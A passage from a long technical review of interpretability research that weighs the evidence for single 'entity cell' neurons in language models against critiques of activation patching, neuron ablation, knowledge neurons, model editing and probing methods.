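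Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need only learn to produce "Rome", so there is no reason to expect it to work for any other landmark. Wu and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from how activations are distributed, since a neuron can track a concept closely and have almost no effect on answers that involve it.

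The entity-cell study avoids this problem, because its search and its injection test used different prompts.

Part of the disagreement is about what the experiments are for. Wu and colleagues say they would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable if we want to know what a network can do when someone intervenes on it, but less helpful if we want to know how the model recalls Obama's wife without intervention. The two sides share an author, Atticus Geiger, who is second author of the reply and also an author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

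The direction (1,1,0)/√2 gets its response to the input from one neuron and its influence on the output from another. The Obama neuron has both. Its activation rises at his name and scales the vector it writes, so the model does write that vector when it processes his name. This rules out the simplest version of the illusion, but other neurons may still normally cancel what this one writes, which Makelov and colleagues describe as an equivalent way for the illusion to arise. In that case, switching the neuron on by itself would have an effect that it never has in ordinary recall.

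### Whole-state patching as a reference

An experimenter needs to measure how much the network itself does at a given site. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose whole-state patching for this. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and replaces the entire state at one site in the first run with the state from the second. Because the method involves no training and no choice of direction, it can only transfer what the network computed at that site.

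It would be natural to expect that copying part of a state changes the answer less than copying all of it. Published experiments with trained directions often find the opposite. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with some geometry. Let **Δ** be the difference between the two states, and let **w** be the sensitivity of the answer to each number in the state. For small changes, the effects of copying the whole state and of copying along a direction **d** of length 1 are

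$$\text{whole} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{\Delta}, \qquad \text{part} = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{\Delta})$$

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a negative total effect. For example, when **Δ** = (1,0) and **w** = (1,1), the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between **Δ** and **w** has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it leaves out the negative part, not because it isolates a concept more cleanly.

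A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks and fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, the trained direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median ratio between the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3 across models. They then changed only the training goal, to reward matching the whole-state effect instead of making the target answer as likely as possible. From the same starting points, training now produced directions whose effects differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3 percent.

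Deeper inside six small models, the trained direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the answer even though copying the whole state had no clear positive effect. Most of these changes were small, but the two methods sometimes differed greatly. In a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at one verb moved the model's verdict by about a tenth as much as swapping the entire review, while the trained direction moved it by 86 percent as much. Freezing the model's attention removed most of that extra effect, so the direction apparently made later positions attend more strongly to the verb.

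For anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its uncertainty. Patch the site alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training goal and not to the site.
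3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the trained direction's effect is, do not treat that effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend freezing attention in every case to see how much of the effect depends on it. The check compares the sizes of effects, so it can miss an unusual route whose effect happens to have the right size. In the tiny network, for example, copying the whole state from the run on 5 gives an output of 5, and so does copying along (1,1,0)/√2. They acknowledge this case.

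Tanyel and Ayvaz's explanation for oversized effects mostly does not apply to the Obama neuron, because Yona and colleagues ranked existing neurons and no training step pushed the neuron towards "Michelle". The exception is the choice of strength, since keeping the best of nine strengths is a very small training step that rewards success. The geometry also doesn't cover strengths above 1. Copying part of a state moves it no further than the difference between the two runs, but a strength of 32 moves the neuron 32 times as far from its average as Obama's name does. A large enough push can exceed the whole-state effect even if its direction wasn't carefully chosen. Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their numbers don't carry over to steering, where researchers add a vector to the state, and injection at high strength looks more like steering than copying.

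The same reference can be used here. One would run the question with Obama's name in it, save the residual stream at the name just after the neuron's layer, and put it in place of the state at X. Yona and colleagues report no such experiment. They compare injection with naming Obama in the prompt, but that changes the whole input, not just the state at X. The test would take only a couple of extra runs per question. However, "Barack Obama" is more than one token, while X is a single token. Later layers may also need information from the first name, so it would be safer to use a placeholder of the same length and patch all of its tokens.

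If whole-state patching restored "Michelle" and the neuron did so at a strength of 1, the neuron's effect would be consistent with what the model ordinarily does at that point. If whole-state patching worked but the neuron needed a strength of 64, the site would matter to recall, but the neuron would probably account for only a small part of what the site normally contributes. It would be worrying if whole-state patching failed but driving the neuron strongly succeeded. I expect one of the first two results for most entities, but nobody has reported the experiment.

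### States that no text produces

Even a modest injection can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that all the natural states of some kind lie inside a circle of radius *r*. A state that combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top is about 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that copying single coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region for any shape except a box lined up with the axes. A neuron's activation is a single coordinate, so the result covers interventions on one neuron, even at normal strength.

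Higher strengths make this more likely. Grant and colleagues say the state may end up far from normal in experiments that multiply internal features by up to 15, and the strengths in the entity-cell study go up to 200. The starting point is also unusual, since probably no single name produces a state that matches the average over many entities.

An unusual state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which it does harm. The network sorts inputs into two classes, and one of its units is inactive on every natural input. Shifting a state by the average difference between the classes changes the network's decision, as intended. But for one of the inputs, the decision changes only because the shift activates that unit. When they move the shifted state back into the natural range, the unit becomes inactive again and the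 decision no longer changes.

They also warn that an intervention may look harmless in one context and change the network's behaviour in another. They therefore recommend testing interventions in many contexts, and two questions per entity cover only a few.

Yona and colleagues do not report the intervention strengths at which the 69 successes occurred, so it is hard to tell how many involved extreme states. Their control with the wrong neuron is somewhat reassuring, because an unnatural state alone can't explain why Obama's neuron in particular brings back facts about Obama.

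### A correct answer and the model's own answer

An intervention can also make a model give a made-up answer. The directions for familiar and unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 show how. They scored each candidate direction by comparing how often it was active on entities the model knew and on entities it didn't. They selected the direction whose worst score across players, films, cities and songs was highest. This favours directions that signal that the model recognises a name, whatever kind of entity it belongs to.

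The unfamiliar-name direction seems to matter in ordinary use. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write along it, the model refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. They also found that strengthening this direction makes later parts of the model attend less to the entity, which disrupts the usual recall of facts.

When the experimenters strengthened the familiar-name direction, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, the player who doesn't exist, including a birth date of August 1, 1994. The experimenters had supplied only the direction and a strength, which they picked using a separate set of questions. By the counting argument, the date must have come from the model's weights, just as "Michelle" did. So an answer can come entirely from the model and still be made up.

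Yona and colleagues guard against this by counting only correct answers. A general signal of familiarity might make the model more likely to name a spouse, but not the right one for most entities. If the right neuron provided only such a signal, the wrong neuron should provide it too, but the wrong neuron restores almost nothing.

The model's own answer can be wrong, so correctness is still not quite the right test. If the neuron gives access to whatever the model has stored about Obama, switching it on should bring back the model's mistakes about him as well as the facts. This could be checked on the 153 questions that the model gets wrong even when the prompt names the entity, by seeing whether switching on the neuron produces the same wrong answer as the name does. The same odd mistake would be stronger evidence of a shared source than the same right answer, which the neuron and the name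 could produce for different reasons.

The runs with the wrong neuron could be more informative too. When the experimenters inject Donald Trump's neuron into "Who is the spouse of X?", the model fails the test if "Michelle" does not return. But if the neuron gives access to answers about Trump, "Melania" should become likely instead. Scoring these runs against the other entity's answers would need no new interventions, and it would show whether the wrong neuron only fails to help or makes the model answer about a different person.

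## Switching neurons off: what suppression shows

Injection shows that the Obama neuron can bring back "Michelle" when the prompt names nobody, but not whether the model depends on the neuron when the prompt names Obama. To test this, Yona and colleagues kept Obama's name in the prompt and multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in 20 steps from 1 (no change) to −3. A negative factor makes the neuron subtract its output vector instead of adding it. They call this procedure negative ablation.

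They scored the damage using log-probabilities. As a baseline, they replaced the entity's name with a few unfamiliar names and averaged the log-probability that the model then gave to the right answer. Their description suggests a score of the form

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}{\log p_{\text{normal}} - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the right answer during the ablation. A score of 1 means that the ablation did no harm, and 0 means that the model does no better than it would for an unknown name.

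At −3, Obama's score fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. Suppose the right answer normally has a probability of 0.6, and 0.001 when the name is unfamiliar. The formula then converts a score of 0.123 to a probability of about 0.002, and a score of 0.996 to about 0.585. The model could still continue the prompt fluently, so the ablation had not simply broken it.

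The automated checks that 131 of the 200 cells passed are built around this test. Yona and colleagues give no numerical threshold for how much damage suppressing a cell must cause, so it is hard to tell how demanding the checks are. The results are messier in other models. In Qwen3-8B, the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the researchers show London and Paris instead, which separate more cleanly. In OLMo, reversing the target's neuron also damaged answers about the control entity, and they suggest that OLMo's cells may be less selective.

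### Reversing a neuron and removing it

Yona and colleagues present the result as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall, but multiplying its activation by −3 does much more than remove it. Suppose that Obama's name normally sets the neuron's activation to 4, that other neurons together add 6 units along the same output vector **v**, and that later layers need a total of at least 5 to recall facts about him.

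| Setting | The neuron adds | Total along **v** | Recall works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Set to zero | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Set to its average over entities (0.1) | 0.1 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Multiplied by −3 | −12 | −6 | No |

In this example the model doesn't need the neuron, yet negative ablation destroys recall, because the reversed output also cancels what the other neurons add. Setting the activation to zero would test whether the model can do without the neuron. The sweep from 1 to −3 passes close to zero, and the score there would be better evidence of whether the neuron is necessary, but Yona and colleagues quote only the score at −3.

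The same arithmetic could also explain why some neurons in Llama and Mistral do damage when reversed but can't restore an answer. They might contribute little in normal use and do harm only because the reversed push is so large.

Setting a neuron to its average tests something slightly different from setting it to zero. Suppose another neuron's activation is 3 for a typical entity and 4 for Obama. Setting it to zero removes all 4 units, including 3 that later layers may rely on for every entity. Setting it to 3 removes only the 1 unit that distinguishes Obama from a typical entity. The average is therefore the better choice for testing whether the model needs the neuron to recall facts about Obama in particular.

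The Trump control is also incomplete. If Trump's name barely activates the Obama neuron, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing. The score of 0.996 is then good evidence that the model doesn't use this neuron to recall facts about Trump, but subtracting so large a vector at *any* name might still wreck the answers about that person. To check, one could subtract the same 12 units of **v** at Trump's name, or subtract an unrelated vector of the same length at Obama's. Yona and colleagues report neither test, so the ablation shows that strongly reversing this neuron's output blocks recall about Obama, not that recall needs the neuron.

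### Knowledge neurons

Researchers had already made a similar argument about single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Damai Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they gradually raised the activation from 0 to its normal value *w̄* and added up the resulting changes in the probability *P* of the correct answer:

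$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

They approximated the integral in 20 steps. As the right-hand side shows, the score is how much setting that neuron to zero lowers the answer's probability. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 normally and 0.5 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.1.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation alone lowered it by only 1.5 percent. Doubling the activation of the knowledge neurons raised the probability by 31 percent.

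The method selects neurons because zeroing them hurts the right answer, so the suppression result is not fully independent evidence. Doubling their activations is a better test, because it takes the neurons outside the range the search covered. The entity-cell ranking used no answers, so it did not select neurons for the damage that suppressing them causes.

Knowledge neurons also behave differently from entity cells. Their average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin (with the answer masked), but 0.019 on texts collected for the first half alone. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation, but 0.09 if they had different relations. A neuron for "the capital of Ireland" is therefore more likely to also be a neuron for "the capital of France" than for "the language of Ireland."

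Dai and colleagues also edited the neurons' output vectors. When they tried to replace one answer with another, the new answer became the model's top answer in 34 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They also zeroed the output vectors of 20 neurons associated with places of birth. This doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on questions about birthplaces, but raised it by only 1 percent on other relations. They presented these studies as preliminary, but the results encouraged the view that a fact is stored in a specific place in the network.

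### The same fact in other words

If a fact were stored in a fixed set of neurons, rewording the question shouldn't change which neurons are found. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Localization* (2024), using three methods for finding knowledge neurons. For each fact, they measured the share of neurons that turned up for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, all three methods classed 77 percent of facts as inconsistent. Even for the facts classed as consistent, the average share was below a fifth.

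They then erased the neurons found for one wording and asked the question in another. The erasure carried over with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones, where 1 would be complete success. Erasing the neurons for every wording at once worked better, but it doubled the model's perplexity. They conclude that for many facts the neurons are associated with the query, and that attention determines which of them activate.

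This is a serious problem for the claim that a neuron stores a fact, but it is less serious for entity cells because of where they act. Dai and colleagues looked for neurons at the blank, where the wording of the whole question has already shaped the model's state. An entity cell acts at the name, in one of the first layers. Attention in a model like Qwen2.5 draws only on earlier tokens, so the cell can be affected by words before the name but not by words after it.

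Other researchers have asked whether knowledge neurons are specific to particular facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and found largely the same neurons for the answers "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust signals that attention has already delivered.

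The rise is puzzling because, if a neuron's score is the probability lost by zeroing it, zeroing any one high-scoring neuron should make the answer less likely. Either the ranking did not distinguish positive from negative scores, or zeroing all 20 neurons at once does not have the summed effect of zeroing each alone. The study also covers one layer of a very small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the criticism applies to BERT.

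Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, got a more favourable result by penalising neurons that scored highly on many different questions. Many of the neurons they discarded promoted common words or option letters such as "A" and "B". In Llama 2 7B, suppressing the remaining neurons affected the questions used to find them 5.6 times as much as questions from other school subjects. An adapted version of the 2021 method had a ratio of 1.0, which means no selectivity. So suppression can be selective in modern models, but this depends heavily on filtering out neurons that score highly across many questions.

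### Grammar neurons and "token expression patterns"

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest criticism of knowledge neurons. The paper applies the attribution method to a rule of grammar, whether a noun takes "this" or "these", rather than to a fact about the world. It uses 1,000 pairs of sentences in which only one determiner is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

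In BERT, the search led to two neurons. One appeared in 93 percent of the noun pairings with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that", and the other in every pairing with "these" or "those". Setting the second neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that the search had not used. By the standards used to locate facts, Niu and colleagues had found where BERT stores grammatical number.

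But the neuron's effects did not exactly follow the grammar. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, because the word occurs more often with plural nouns, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The effects were also small, and after suppression the model preferred the ungrammatical determiner in at most 5.2 percent of sentence pairs. Similar edits to factual neurons had succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts. A 29 percent fall in probability often isn't enough to change the model's answer, since "Dublin" at 0.43 may still be far more likely than any other city.

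Niu and colleagues' third argument concerns ROME, a different method that rewrites a weight matrix in one MLP layer. They used it to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". When the prompt began with the city instead, the edited model still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada and Rome the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The edits succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on the original wording but much less often on reversed statements and synonyms.

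They conclude that MLPs store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Such a pattern makes certain words likely to follow others, and it may look like a rule or a fact without being as general as either.

The grammar result shows that the attribution method can't prove a neuron stores knowledge, because it finds any neurons that affect the chosen word. The result doesn't show that facts are absent from the same layers, which could store both grammar and facts. The failed reversals are also ambiguous. The model may never have had a unified fact about Ottawa, or it may have one and the edit changed only one route to it. Testing the edited model can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking an unedited model the reversed questions might.

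A pattern linking "spouse of Barack Obama" to "Michelle" would not explain why the Obama neuron stands out on prompts about other attributes. The complaint about small effects doesn't fit this neuron either, if a score of 0.123 means something like a fall from 0.6 to 0.002. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Niu and colleagues set their neurons to zero, while Yona and colleagues used −3.

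Lexical priming is still a possibility, since reversing a neuron that primes words connected with Obama would make all of them less likely. One could test this by stating in the prompt that Obama's wife is called Michelle, then asking the question. If negative ablation blocks recall, the model should still be able to copy the name. If "Michelle" is still unlikely, the reversed vector may be suppressing the word itself. It might also have damaged the link between the two mentions of Obama, so a second version of the test should state the answer without naming him. Yona and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

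### Where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Niu and colleagues' objections concern what a neuron holds. Separately, a successful intervention may not show where the information is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of locating the information for 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already recalled correctly.

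The first way, causal tracing, adds random noise to the subject's name. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies clean states back into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Layers that restore more of it presumably carry more of the fact. The second way is to edit the fact with ROME at a given layer and see how well the edit works.

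Edits generally did not work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than about another 3 percent of the variation. The pattern also held when they located facts by zeroing states. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others.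 If so, many layers could store a fact even though only some do.

This is consistent with Yona and colleagues' description of the Obama neuron as an access point to facts stored elsewhere. It matters more for anyone who hopes to delete information by suppressing a neuron. Negative ablation changes an activation while the model runs but leaves every weight unchanged, so the facts remain in whichever layers hold them. Another prompt might retrieve them without using the neuron.

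### When other parts make up for the loss

A small drop in performance after suppression can also be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. Suppose a layer normally adds 3 units of support for "Michelle". When the experimenter removes it, a later layer adds 2 units more than usual, so the total falls by only 1. Anyone who judged the first layer only by that drop would underestimate its normal contribution by two thirds.

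Compensation can occur without a backup system. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to push down whichever token is currently the most likely. If damage upstream makes that token less dominant, these layers may push it down less, which offsets part of the drop. They were surprised to find compensation in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

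Several neurons may also carry the same information from the start. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of how models look up facts about computer networks, cites earlier work on such "degenerate" neurons, any one of which can be removed with little effect. The study ranked neurons by how informative their activity was and by how much damage removing them did. The two rankings identified the same responsible neuron in only one of five models.

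So a neuron may contribute a good deal even if suppressing it has little effect. The large negative multiplier can overwhelm backups that would hide the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The test Yona and colleagues chose is therefore good at detecting whether a neuron *can* matter, but it is less informative about whether the model needs it.

### Needed without being about anything

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part is specialised for a function because removing it severely disrupts that function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated this with a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a close relative of the processor in the Atari game console, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong,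 Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. For some of these, the only game that stopped was Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist might conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on an operation that the other two don't need.

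Language models also have some neurons that all their abilities depend on. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons can ruin a model with billions of parameters. Three models with about 70 billion parameters each then scored zero on factual questions, mathematics and programming. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes similar "keystone" neurons, and shows that setting them to ordinary nonzero values causes the same collapse as setting them to zero. A model can't name Obama's wife without these neurons, but they aren't specific to Obama, since the model fails at unrelated tasks without them too.

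The Trump control rules out this extreme case for the Obama neuron, since the model still answered questions about Trump. It doesn't rule out the subtler case of the Donkey Kong transistor, where the other games also still ran. A part with a general function can easily look specific to one game when only three are compared, and the published Obama curve has only one control. The neuron might be needed for questions about Democratic politicians, or people from Hawaii, and Trump is neither. Joe Biden, Bill Clinton and Michelle Obama would be stricter controls.

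The entity-cell study has one advantage over the transistor experiment, in which Jonas and Kording knew only what broke when they removed a part. Yona and colleagues had also chosen each neuron for its response to a name, and injecting it later brought back answers about the same entity. A neuron with a purely general function would be unlikely to pass all three tests, but one that serves a few related entities could pass them easily. In the study's own list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and all four entries passed the filter.

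## What a neuron responds to and what probes can read

The suppression results don't show whether the Obama neuron is specific to Obama, to a wider group of people, or only to his surname. To narrow this down, researchers can record which texts activate the neuron without suppressing it. Yona and colleagues did this by repeating their search with different versions of the same name.

### One neuron for several forms of a name

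When Yona and colleagues varied the spelling and phrasing of "Barack Obama", most versions led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form share a top neuron, as do versions of "Paris" in several scripts. They take this as evidence that the neurons give access to a "canonical identity", the person or thing itself, however its name is written.

The results for FBI and Paris rule out the simplest alternative, that each neuron matches a particular string of letters. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" have no word in common, and Paris in another script may not share a single character with the English spelling. The FBI neuron is in layer 2, so three attention layers come before it and can carry information from earlier words to the last token. This is presumably how the model can treat "Investigation" differently after "Federal Bureau of". The Obama results are weaker evidence, because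 versions that only change the first name or add a title still end in "Obama".

The test covers only three names, and the FBI is not among the 200 entities in the main study. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave much the same results. Yona and colleagues report that in Qwen3-8B, most versions of Obama's name lead to "closely related" neurons. This is hard to interpret because neurons are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two neighbours need not have anything in common.

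In other model families, the search found the same top neuron much less often: 50 percent of the time in Llama, 40 percent in Mistral, and 30 percent in OLMo and OpenLLaMA. These rates are still far above chance, which would be close to zero with hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from. They are based on ten attempts per probe, so the differences between models don't mean much. Llama has the highest rate of the four, yet it is one of the two models where injection hardly ever worked, so a neuron may respond reliably to a name in many forms and still give an experimenter very little control over the answers.

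### Three pairs of names with the same neuron

Yona and colleagues also publish the top neuron for each of the 200 entities, and this list makes the idea of a canonical identity less convincing. It contains only 197 different neurons because three pairs of entities share one: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, one name is the last word of the other. The search reads activations at the last token of a name, so for the football club it reads them at the end of "Madrid". The shared neuron seems to respond only to the last word of the name.

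However, the one other pair of this kind on the list, Mexico and New Mexico, has different top neurons, in layers 1 and 4, so names that share a last word don't always share a top neuron. This may be because "Madrid" in the club's name refers to the city, just as "Troy" in "Helen of Troy" refers to Troy, and the Empire of Japan was Japan at an earlier time. "Mexico" in "New Mexico" does not refer to the country. The neurons may therefore respond to any mention of a place, including one inside a longer name. Four pairs are too few to establish this, but if it is right, neuron 10,473 in layer 2 could be a good neuron for the city of Madrid, and the mistake would be to list it as the football club's cell as well.

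The results of the automated checks partly fit this explanation. The same neuron passed for Troy but failed for Helen of Troy, as one would expect if it matters to facts about the city and the model recalls facts about Helen in some other way. But the Madrid neuron passed for both the city and the club. That could happen if the questions about the club depend on its location, since damaging the model's access to Madrid would then damage those answers too.

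Because the city and the club share the Madrid neuron, switching it on at X gives later layers no information about which one X is, except perhaps through how strongly the neuron is activated. If the model answers a question about the club correctly, the wording of the question must have helped. For example, "What sport does X play?" makes sense only for the club.

Finding out what the Obama neuron responds to would require phrases that contain the word "Obama" but don't refer to the person, or refer to him without using the word. For example, a phrase about the Japanese city of Obama can end in exactly the same token as the president's name. The table shows which phrases should activate the neuron under three explanations.

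| Phrase | Responds to the written word "Obama" | Responds to the name in any form | Responds to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Обама" (Russian spelling) | No | Yes | Yes |
| "the Japanese city of Obama" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Barack" | No | No | Yes |

The Japanese city of Obama is the most informative case. If the neuron is as active there as on "Barack Obama", that would be evidence against the claim that it encodes the man's identity. "Michelle Obama" would be a poorer test, because a high activation could come from either the shared surname or her close association with him. "Joe Biden" would test for association without the shared name. A negative result for "Barack" would be hard to interpret, since the model might identify him only after layer 2. For a place, one could compare "Beijing" with its older English name, "Peking".

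Such a test should also report how active the neuron is on each phrase. The published list gives only the top neuron for each name, so it doesn't show whether Mexico's neuron is inactive on "New Mexico" or active but ranked second.

### Information that a probe can read

In Llama, where the search found few neurons that work as handles, the model may still hold information about who a text concerns, spread over many neurons. To look for it, researchers would normally train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal state. If a probe can predict from the state at a person's name whether the person is a politician, that does not show that the model has worked this out or that it uses the information.

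The probe may have done the work itself. If it has enough adjustable numbers, it can memorise which names belong to politicians, and all it needs from the model is some trace of which name the text contains. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with what they called control tasks. In this example, one would toss a coin for each name, label the name accordingly wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. There is nothing to understand about a coin toss, so a probe can do well only by memorising. They compare the two accuracies:

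$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the probe is right 95 percent of the time about politicians and 90 percent of the time about coin tosses, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the first result is weak evidence about the model. The 95 percent would be much more informative if the probe got only 55 percent on the coin tosses. Even then, the probe may depend on something that is only correlated with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is.

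The model may also not use a property that a probe can read. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests this by erasing the property from the model's state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and remove from the state the direction that the probe uses.
2. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction too.
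3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Run the model with all of these directions removed, and measure how much worse it does.

Many researchers stop after removing one direction, which *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed can give misleading results. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, so that its state is (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read the value perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. If they use the second, its output doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model never needed the information.

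Jiang found both patterns in small models that process sequences. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a newly trained probe was as accurate as before. In another model, which had to track whether a count was odd or even, removing one direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percent, while removing all the directions that linear probes could use destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Removing the same number of random directions did little damage, so the loss was not just due to how much of the state was removed. The method can miss information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

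A study of moral judgment shows that a model may make little use of information that can be read from it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of short phrases about conduct, each with a better and a worse version. Some pairs differed morally, others in etiquette, prudence, taste or quality of reasoning. The models could tell these standards apart. When asked which one a phrase concerned, they gave the highest probability to the human annotators' choice in 81 to 92 percent of cases. But the attention heads that drive moral verdicts played just as large a part in the other verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing from one layer a direction that carries the moral category weakened the preference for the morally better version by only 2 to 11 percent.

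By Jiang's argument, this may understate how much the models rely on the category, because other directions and layers could still encode it. The finding about the heads avoids this problem and also suggests that the category contributes little to the verdict.

Liga and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the Obama neuron needs. They had used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on moral prompts, but those prompts all ended in "is morally". When they varied the word and the subject separately, the features responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. A search that always uses the same word can't show whether a feature responds to the word or to the subject, and the same is true of a search that always uses the same surname.

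*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Minerva-7B, another language model. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but an ablation based on the probe changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than a control using an unrelated token. The paper concludes that the probe found a real representation that does not affect what the model writes. If the ablation removed only the probe's own direction, Jiang's objection fully applies, and the model may have kept using another copy of the information.

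A probe's failure is also poor evidence that a site doesn't affect the model's answer. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers where probes could recover little about the count, but copying in the state from another image changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the same parts of the image, but copying no longer changed the answer.

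The evidence for the Obama neuron is stronger than for most things that probes find. Nobody trained a classifier to find it, so no probe could have memorised the answer, and the interventions show that its activation can affect the model's output. But both kinds of intervention used the same names as the search, so they can't show whether the neuron carries information about a person or about a name. The recordings matter more for that question.

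### Neurons that mix concepts

Until recently, many researchers would have doubted that it made sense to look for an Obama neuron. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the best-known counterexample to the idea that a neuron represents a single concept was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent each concept by a combination of neurons.

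Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. Each colour gets a direction, and the three directions are spread evenly around a circle:

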